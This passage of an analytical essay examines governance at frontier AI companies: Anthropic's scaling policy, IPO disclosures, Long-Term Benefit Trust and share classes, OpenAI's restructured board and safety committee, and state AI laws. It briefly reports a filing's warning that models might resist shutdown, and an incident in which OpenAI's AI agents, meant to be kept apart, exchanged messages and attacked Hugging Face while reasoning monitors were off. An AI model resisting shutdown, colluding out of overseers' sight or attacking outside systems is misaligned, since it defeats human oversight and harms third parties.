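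Strict rules are therefore most reliable when they are cheap to follow. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 rule, which it could afford, and dropped the pause rule before it applied. The example leaves out that a broken promise loses more trust when many people relied on it, and a company may fear that loss more than any single delay. But R would have to be enormous to outweigh the cost of a long pause at a company that took in $16.8 billion in three months.

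A flexible policy is easier to keep, and Karnofsky argues that people assess risk more honestly when a bad result does not automatically halt the business. But outsiders cannot tell from the text what the company will do when a test goes badly. They have to wait for the next report to see how it justified its decision. Even a flexible policy can be revised often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them between late February and early July 2026.

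Both kinds of rule would be more useful to investors if someone outside the company could enforce them. Some state laws now require frameworks, but they let companies write most of the contents.

### What the prospectus told investors

In the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic tells investors that its public purpose may conflict with their financial returns, and that it may not achieve that purpose. The founders hold a share that always carries 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote, so buyers of the public shares could not overrule a decision to put the purpose ahead of returns.

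Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages to risk in its own filing that year. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might try to resist being shut down. It also warned that the insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

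The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of its candour. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a long list helps protect them against later lawsuits. Zvi found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. David Hsu of the Wharton School, however, called the risk "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences", because the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

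The filing is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. He had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed a legal speed limit on it. By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and says that the company will lose to its rivals without it. An investor could not tell from the essays and the prospectus which Anthropic would follow if they conflicted.

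Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety, Wang and Soni report, although it called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The best public figure, which the company released in September 2026, is that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $9 billion in the first half of the year. If that week was typical, safety research used less than about $540 million of that, or 3 percent of revenue, because much of the computing power served customers rather than research.

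The estimate leaves out salaries and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, but it still shows that safety research has not cost shareholders much. For comparison, OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power.

A long pause would harm investors more than a short delay, and is less likely, partly because of Anthropic's spending commitments. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company has committed roughly $500 billion to chips and data centres, and it cannot cancel many of these commitments, some of which run for ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $50 billion a year, more than its revenue in the year to September. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to delay a model for some months. During a long pause, however, it would have to keep paying these bills while sales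 fell.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. AP reported that they closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, according to Fortune, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it. At that price the company was worth roughly $2.2 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in a funding round earlier in the year.

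The warnings did not scare buyers away. It is harder to tell whether they lowered the price, as Axios had suggested Anthropic's legal duty to the public might. The 2.5 percent discount in the earlier example would be about $55 billion at the December price, but nobody could detect it in a share that rose 17 percent in a day and lost the whole gain within a week. There is also no otherwise identical company without the safety commitments to compare Anthropic with.

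Buyers may accept a high price for opposite reasons. Some may expect the company's leaders never to make an expensive sacrifice. Others may think that caution attracts customers, and Anthropic itself claims in the filing that the market will reward safety. The price does not show which group is larger.

The share price is an even poorer guide to the risk of extinction. Zvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. Investors have no financial reason to pay less for the shares because of that possibility, since no other investment would do better. They do have a financial reason to worry about smaller disasters that would bring lawsuits, new laws or a forced pause.

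Anthropic's share price will be more informative when the company next makes a costly safety decision. Anthropic was still private when it restricted Mythos, fought the Pentagon and called for a slowdown, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted. If it now held back a model and its shares fell 10 percentage points more than those of other AI companies, investors would have unexpectedly lost about $220 billion. A small fall would suggest that they had expected the decision or thought it would cost little. A large fall would reflect both lost sales and the news that a model was dangerous enough to hold back, so even that would not measure the cost of the decision alone.

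## How Anthropic divides power between founders, trustees and investors

Anthropic's next costly safety decision will depend mainly on the seven founders who run the company and the trustees who choose most of its directors. The investors who would bear most of the cost have much less say.

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024). Amodei said that watching the crisis made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach". But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing that structure, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* (2023) that she could imagine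 a similar crisis at Anthropic.

The founders began the design well before the crisis, writing an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the company's investment documents in 2021 and creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust in mid-2023. At OpenAI, the directors themselves were responsible for protecting the mission. Anthropic's trustees only choose directors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can take away their power. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's need for money had limited its choices, whereas Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted". Sutskever and Murati gave no one the role of protecting the mission at their own new companies.

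### What the trust can do

Most trusts hold property for particular people, but Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, and its trustees serve an aim instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this aim mirrors the company's own, and that the trustees must combine the pursuit of profit with the mission and the interests of people the company affects. The trustees therefore have no instruction to put safety first.

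In 2023 Anthropic said the trust would give directors an incentive to use the freedom a public benefit corporation allows them. It expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure executives test models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

The trustees' main power comes from a special share, called Class T, which lets them elect certain directors and remove those directors at any time, apparently without giving a reason. They also receive advance notice of some major corporate actions and can ask the company for information. Anthropic may refuse these requests for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

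The trustees gained the right to elect directors in stages, so that Anthropic could correct mistakes in an untried design. At first they could elect one of five directors. According to Fried and Reiter, they would gain a second seat in May 2026 or when the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or when it had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that TIME expected the trustees to have the right to elect a majority by November 2024. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats, four of them for the trust.

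Filling those seats took much longer. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's directors were a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another of the trust's directors, the software executive Jay Kreps, stepped down five weeks later. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, calculated that this left the trust with three directors out of six, and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

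### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year:

- Jason Matheny, head of RAND
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruist organisation

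Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, when he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. By the autumn of 2026, only Shah remained of the original five. The other two trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and two seats were empty.

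The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they neither gain from a profitable release nor lose from a delay. However, Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

One trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favoured the company as a trustee, but a rule against owning shares does little to protect a trustee's independence if the trustee can later take a senior job at the company. OpenAI's outside directors had less to gain from pleasing their chief executive.

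### Five classes of shares

By 2026 Anthropic's founders owned very little of it. Weinberg and Pau put Amodei's stake at roughly 2 percent in August, one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. An ordinary listing would have given outside investors most of the votes, so Anthropic created a new share for the founders and divided its stock into five classes:

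| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
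| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain special matters | No |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Straits Times reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei would hold two of those three seats. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also chairs the board.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority directs the single Class F share, so four founders can decide any general vote. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options and unvested shares. At the valuation on the first day of trading, that was about 1.4 percent of the company each, or a little over 5 percent for four founders together.

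The founders' Class A shares, roughly 9 percent of the company, also carry votes. When the founders agree, these shares add almost 5 points to the 50.1 percent. Issuing more shares will not reduce the 50.1 percent.

Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no more say in a general vote than an employee holding only Class E shares has. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

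### What happens when the founders leave

A founder loses membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", a legal term that usually means serious misconduct. When two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the Class F share begins to expire, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it.

Once that happens, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A hostile investor who won every vote would need at least two elections to replace most of the directors subject to ordinary elections, so companies once used this structure to discourage takeovers. Most large American companies now elect every director annually.

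Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But losing the founders' votes would also make the trust more vulnerable, because public shareholders would then hold nearly all the general votes. If the rules for the kill switch stayed the same, outside investors could use it to take away the trustees' power without the founders' agreement.

Anthropic has also planned for losing control of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This safeguard is weak because those provisions leave the directors free to choose profit over safety in most cases.

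### Who can use the kill switch

In 2023 Anthropic described its kill switch, which it calls a failsafe, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic would have had more time to fix the design and the stakes would be higher.

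Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' article gave the size of that majority. In 2024 a blogger obtained the company's founding document from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the trust's powers in that document required a shareholder vote and the approval of 75 percent of the directors. On a seven-member board that means six directors, at least three of them chosen by the trust. The trustees could have blocked the change by replacing any of their directors who supported it. But the trust also rested on a separate agreement that nobody outside had seen, which might have given shareholders an easier way to change the trust's powers.

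The listing made the founders' votes central. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors probably cannot do so alone. If the threshold is 85 percent and the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards it, all the other Class A shareholders together could reach only 49.9 percent. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of those votes. Even if only Class A shares counted, the founders' 9 percent would be more than half of the 15 percent needed to block a change.

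Zvi explains that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes on the trust's future will therefore keep less of any rise in the share price. They may be more willing than their colleagues to support a costly safety decision, although their chosen charities would still lose money. At OpenAI, the staff's financial stakes may have helped to defeat the directors.

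Before the listing, Fried and Reiter credited the kill switch with making mission guardians answer to investors. It now makes the trustees answer mainly to the founders and staff. That should prevent a crisis like OpenAI's more effectively than a vote by distant shareholders would, because the people who could paralyse the company by leaving also have a lawful way to get what they want. It does much less to protect outside investors from decisions that the founders and trustees agree on.

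### If the trustees want to delay a model

If tests suggested that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the founders might think the safeguards were good enough while the trustees wanted three more months of testing.

The trustees cannot order a delay. They can ask for the test results and put their case to the directors, including the two on the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. If all four directors chosen by the trust agreed, they could outvote the other three. Some board decisions need more than a simple majority. If this were one of them, the trustees would also have to persuade directors elected with the founders' votes.

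The trustees could replace directors who refused to support a delay. The new directors would still have to judge the evidence themselves, and they would depend on the company's researchers to explain it. But if they voted for a three-month delay, the law on public benefit corporations would protect them.

The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust. A shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, so much of the delay might pass before anyone voted. Customers would also learn from a public fight that the people responsible for the mission thought the model unsafe. The founders therefore have reason to accept a short delay. A year's delay would be worth fighting, and the trustees would probably lose.

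Fried expects bargaining of this kind. He told Gioino that guardians will back off if investors strongly object, and that they can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far". Since the listing, the objections that matter most would come from the founders. Fried also warned that having to win the trustees' support could throw "sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, even without open conflict.

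### If outside investors want the trustees removed

Now suppose the directors agree to a long delay, the shares fall sharply and large investment funds blame the trustees.

The funds cannot vote on who the trustees are. They could oppose the three directors who stand for general election, but the founders' 50.1 percent would decide the result. Shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough can also go to court to enforce the trust's rules. A lawsuit would help if the trustees had ignored shareholders' interests altogether, but probably not if they had considered those interests and still preferred a delay.

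The funds would therefore need the founders' help to use the kill switch. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that examines AI companies' safety commitments, suspected that investors such as Amazon and Google might hold enough shares for the necessary majority. But those two companies have no general votes under the share classes created for the listing.

Investors could still sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive to pay staff in shares and might make employees less patient with the trustees. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2023, has so much cash that investors could not quickly leave it short of money.

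### If the trustees want a new chief executive

A dispute over the chief executive would come closest to repeating OpenAI's crisis. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, and NDTV Profit reports the same based on the prospectus. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, but it elects most of the board, which does.

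If the trustees stopped believing what Dario Amodei tells them and wanted to dismiss him, they would have to persuade four directors, and could replace any who disagreed. If a simple majority is enough, those four could dismiss him even if both Amodeis and the remaining director voted against it. Only three trustees are in office, so a very small group could start the process.

A sudden dismissal of the chief executive is less likely at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI because it would involve both the trustees and the directors. The four directors who removed Altman had to persuade only one another. Anthropic's trustees would need to convince directors who know the chief executive and can question the evidence, or replace those directors and alert the whole company to the dispute. This protection is weaker if the directors rely on the trustees for their information.

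Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board, because the trustees do not control his seat. He would also apparently keep his vote in Founder LLC unless the dismissal was for cause. That would give the directors a reason to claim misconduct and Amodei a reason to contest it, so a loss of trust could turn into a legal dispute over whether there was cause.

If Amodei were dismissed, the other six founders would decide most of what followed. If at least four sided with him, they could use the Class F vote and seek the employees' support to overrule the trust and bring him back. If at least four sided with the trustees, the dismissal would probably stand, and the founders' votes would protect his successor. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft because they had no vote. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, but they would have less need to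 because they would have a formal way to reverse the decision.

### Whether the trust has any real power

AI Lab Watch argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The mere threat of the shareholders' kill switch might be enough to deter the trustees from objecting. Since the listing, the same criticism has applied to the founders and employees.

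The trustees cannot stop founders who have the staff behind them, which seriously limits the trust's power. They can still force the founders to explain themselves, delay a decision and make themselves harder to overrule. Their power is similar to an American president's veto, which gives the president real influence even though Congress can override it, because assembling the votes takes time and uses up political support.

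Anthropic argued in its defence in 2023 that such a new arrangement was unlikely to be right first time, so shareholders needed a way to repair it. The company called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example for others. Fried agrees that the kill switch has never been tested in a real conflict. He thinks other companies might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

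The trustees' slowness in filling their board seats supports the critics more than any clause does. TIME expected the trustees to have the right to elect a majority by November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce a trustee-elected majority until about 17 months later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees were taking time to find good directors or were merely passive. Either way, for most of the trust's existence, the directors it had chosen could not outvote the others.

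### An agreement that outsiders could not read

For years the public had to judge the trust from summaries written by Anthropic and its lawyers. AI Lab Watch complained that the company had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the majority that could overrule the trustees. AI Lab Watch saw little harm in publishing at least the percentages, and suspected that the details would make Anthropic look bad.

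The founding document that the blogger later obtained made the arrangement look better in some respects, including the rule that 75 percent of directors must approve changes. But the unpublished agreement still mattered, because it might let shareholders avoid the protections in the founding document.

Anthropic partly answered the complaint when it went public, because its prospectus disclosed the founders' 50.1 percent, the different share classes and the rules for replacing departed founders. But it disclosed these only when investors needed them. By then, customers and the public had relied on the trust's reputation for three years without knowing how easily shareholders could change the trust.

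### Whether the trustees know enough about AI safety

Zvi describes the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Kingston argues that Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke may understand public health, foreign policy and economic disruption, but none has a background in alignment. Christiano did, and nobody with comparable expertise had replaced him by the autumn of 2026. Bernanke at least takes the danger seriously, having endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the threat from superintelligent AI.

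Anthropic still describes the trust as a body of five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but two seats are empty. The trust could use them to add safety expertise without changing any rules.

Generalists could also make good trustees. The founders already know a lot about AI, and trustees from the same circle might repeat their mistakes. An economist or a public health expert is more likely to ask questions the founders have not considered. But such trustees need independent technical advice to judge the answers. Without it, they may have to choose between trusting the founders completely and removing them on suspicion, which is close to the position OpenAI's outside directors were in.

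The lack of safety specialists matters most if Amodei acts on his promise to stop building AI if it proves impossible to do so safely. The directors chosen by the trust could outvote him, and both they and the trustees have a duty to consider shareholders' interests. The trust might then resist a pause, even though it was created to protect the mission from commercial pressure. The founders could still try to overrule it with the employees' help.

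### Entrenched founders

Anthropic gave the founders a majority of general votes, which protected them from almost everyone except the trustees. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the company warned investors that the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies. The arrangement could make a takeover harder, and the founders' and trustees' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

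The trust has added to one founder's influence. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors. The company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. The trustees still decide whom they elect, but she helps run the board's own process for finding candidates.

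Anthropic replies that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also spreads their power more widely than some technology companies do. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has similarly concentrated power at SpaceX, while no Anthropic founder can direct the Class F share alone. Anthropic's founders also cannot choose a majority of the directors, although together with the employees they can overrule the people who do.

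Anthropic's seven founders can check one another in a way a single founder could not, but they are not independent. They left OpenAI together, and two of them are siblings. Their long agreement has kept Anthropic stable, but it also leaves outsiders little chance of correcting a mistake that all seven share.

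## OpenAI's rebuilt governance and proposals for outside control

Anthropic's founders could choose almost any structure, but OpenAI had to negotiate because it began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Latsonas recounts that those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, raised the possibility of blocking its conversion into a more ordinary business. In the resulting company, investors own most of the shares but cannot choose the directors.

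### A more experienced board

The three-member board that took over when Altman returned had grown to eight by December 2025, and Summers was no longer on it. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman and five people who joined after the crisis:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation
- Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University
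- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, the founder of an infrastructure investment firm
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive

David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the board later. These directors have far more experience with large organisations than the ones who dismissed Altman, so they are less likely to repeat the mistakes that Sutskever blamed on inexperience.

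It is less clear that the directors are more independent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and legal advocates who opposed the company's restructuring, points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are important OpenAI customers. The board decides for itself whether such a tie compromises a director's judgment. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the directors as largely deferring to Altman.

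### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

Investors wanted OpenAI to drop its limits on profit. In late 2024 they put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. That December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a minority shareholder and would spend its money on health care, education and science. The nonprofit's directors would have lost their power over the company.

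The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

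The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth $5 trillion or more. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this reward could tempt the foundation's directors to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

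The old nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent, plus a right to profits above the caps, which it might never have collected. The foundation therefore has much more to lose when its directors make a cautious decision. If they block a product that would have added $100 billion to the company's value, the foundation forgoes $26 billion that it could have given away.

### What the attorneys general required

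The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI the day before the conversion. Delaware issued its own list of conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises. Together with the new company's certificate of incorporation, they divide power as follows:

| Decision | Who decides | Main limit |
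|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation alone | It must keep its special Class N shares |
| Removing directors | The foundation, or other shareholders with two-thirds of their votes | Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Safety and security matters | The company's directors, with approval from the foundation's safety committee | Directors may consider only the mission |
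| Stopping a model's release | The safety committee | None from the company's own risk thresholds, even if they would allow the release |
| Other business | The company's directors | They must balance the mission, profit and other people's interests |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The company, with the foundation's written approval | California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice |

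Shareholders other than the foundation would find it hard to remove a director whom it supports, because removal takes two-thirds of their votes. They own 74 percent of the company, so on the October 2025 figures, and if each share has one vote, they need about 49 percent of all shares. Without Microsoft they have only 47 percent, so they need its support. Even if they removed the director, the foundation could fill the seat with somebody similar, which is why Fried and Reiter think the power "appears to have little bite". Not For Private Gain takes the power more seriously and warns that shareholders could use it to punish directors who care too much about the mission.

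The rule for safety and security goes further than the law on public benefit corporations. OpenAI's directors must put safety ahead of profit on these matters, whereas Anthropic's directors are only allowed to, and OpenAI's certificate protects its directors from liability for doing so. But OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security". Fried and Reiter think that many AI projects are likely to raise safety questions, so the directors could often ignore profit. A narrow reading would limit the rule to a few decisions about releasing models. Investors cannot tell which reading the directors will choose, and the contract that gives the committee its right of approval goes to the attorneys general but not to the public.

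OpenAI's nonprofit also gave up some of its power. It used to manage the business, and OpenAI had reserved AGI for it to govern. Its only special rights over AGI now are to choose directors and approve safety decisions. The company had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, which promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. Not For Private Gain doubts that this promise is legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

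The attorneys general gained the clearest role in enforcing the mission. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Fried and Reiter's "agents without principals" therefore answer to an official, but one elected by the voters of a state with about a million people. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, means or political influence to supervise the company effectively.

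### A committee that can stop a release

Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He does not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. He testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused a delay on many other occasions. He said he had met no resistance.

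This testimony counts against the claim that directors who can put safety first will unsettle a company, because OpenAI delayed models without a public quarrel. It also partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not describe the models, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A company has little reason to resist a short, cheap delay, so the testimony does not show what would happen if the committee blocked an important model for a year.

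OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. A power to stop releases could not have prevented it, because the models were still in testing. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models and can require better safeguards, but to do so it has to know that something is wrong. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to one of OpenAI's tests but advised that they did not need to stop it. The programs that monitor the models' reasoning were not running on those tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

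Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They could get staff, because California's agreement obliges the company to provide the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board makes the final decision about what it reasonably needs. Until they have staff, they depend on what the company tells them, much as the directors did in 2023.

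Outside researchers could reduce that dependence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could let investors check some of what directors believe about the danger. But OpenAI invited them voluntarily, and they have no power over a release.

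### Could it happen again?

OpenAI's directors still have the power to dismiss Altman. If the company's board consists of the nine people who also sit on the foundation's board, five of the eight directors other than Altman could dismiss him. Six of the foundation's eleven directors could also replace the company's board with people willing to do so.

The new rules might give the directors stronger legal grounds for dismissing Altman than their predecessors had. If they concluded that he had misled them about a safety review, they could argue that this was a safety matter, and the certificate would then forbid them to consider how much his dismissal would cost investors. The wording allows this argument, though a court might reject it because choosing a chief executive affects the whole business.

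Fried and Reiter conclude that the 2025 structure leaves the risk of "double trouble" largely intact. The foundation's directors still choose their own successors, investors still cannot replace them, and the new legal duties do little to protect investors' returns. But Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis in the short run. The current directors were presumably chosen partly because others expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. They would also achieve little by holding OpenAI back if rivals and departing staff carried on the work, and they can direct the foundation's share of the profits to causes they favour.

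Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, expect the risk to grow over the coming decades, because nobody can predict who will hold these seats. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. The agreement with California had required a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the agreement, criticises OpenAI for doing the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's eleven directors were not also on the company's board.

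Christiano fits the critics' description of a fearful director better than anyone on the 2023 board whose views are known. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. At the earlier valuation of human life, removing a hundredth of that 4 percent risk could have a value of up to $32 trillion, far more than OpenAI is worth. He says the figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model, so nobody can check them.

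His position limits how far he could act on his fears. He has one of eleven votes at the foundation and none on the company's board, where the OpenAI Foundation made him an observer. He can influence the release of models through the committee, but he cannot vote to dismiss the chief executive. His fears are also public, unlike most directors' estimates of the danger. Investors can read roughly how he sees the danger and that he favours slowing development where necessary, so nobody should be surprised if he later votes to delay a model.

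OpenAI is also reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not end the foundation's control as long as the foundation kept its Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

### The question Musk's lawsuit left open

OpenAI's directors failed to keep Altman out in 2023, and Musk later asked a court to remove him. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that Musk also wanted Brockman removed and more than $100 billion in damages for the nonprofit. The newspaper judged that a victory for Musk would have destabilised the company.

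In May 2026, a jury unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The finding was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars on it, or what they would have owed a donor who sued in time.

Musk's lawsuit shows that enforcing a mission through the courts could be as disruptive as enforcing it from the boardroom. A judge with no fear of AI could have removed two of OpenAI's leaders at a competitor's request. Musk lost only because he sued too late, so the attorneys general remain best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission, and they have agreed to a structure that no court has tested.

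### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. They present this as an answer to the problems that led companies to invent conflict-ridden structures. A company with such a committee might not need a nonprofit or a trust above it.

This would weaken the premise that directors answer to no one, because investors at a company with an ordinary board could vote out the committee's members. The committee would also have a known role, so its interventions would be easier to anticipate than a sudden vote by the whole board. But it would not make anyone's estimate of the danger easier to check, and directors may be reluctant to cost investors money if investors can replace them.

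OpenAI's experience suggests that the committee's staff, information and powers matter more than its existence. A law that required only the committee could produce part-time directors who learn of problems from the press. The proposal is also for start-ups, so it might not apply to Google or Meta, which build advanced models within much larger businesses.

### A fixed process for dismissing a chief executive

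A narrower remedy would address how OpenAI's directors acted in 2023. A company's rules could require the board to put its allegations in writing, hire an outside investigator, let the chief executive respond and publish its reasons. The board could suspend the chief executive on full pay during the inquiry and would have to find a willing successor before making a final decision.

Such a process would address the part of the third premise that concerns people. An investigator can often establish whether an executive lied about a safety review, even though nobody can establish the probability that a model will cause extinction. Staff and partners who could read the findings would have less reason to retaliate on the basis of rumours. The process would not remove the directors' fears or their power to dismiss executives.

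They would also lose the secrecy that the 2023 board relied on. A chief executive with weeks to prepare could win over a director or organise the staff, and witnesses might refuse to speak if their complaints would be published. Nvidia's case suggests that announcing an investigation is not enough to prevent a crisis, and that a listed company will not necessarily give its reasons publicly.

### State laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

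California, New York and Illinois have turned some voluntary safety promises into legal duties. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has, since January 2026, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Illinois law starts on the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

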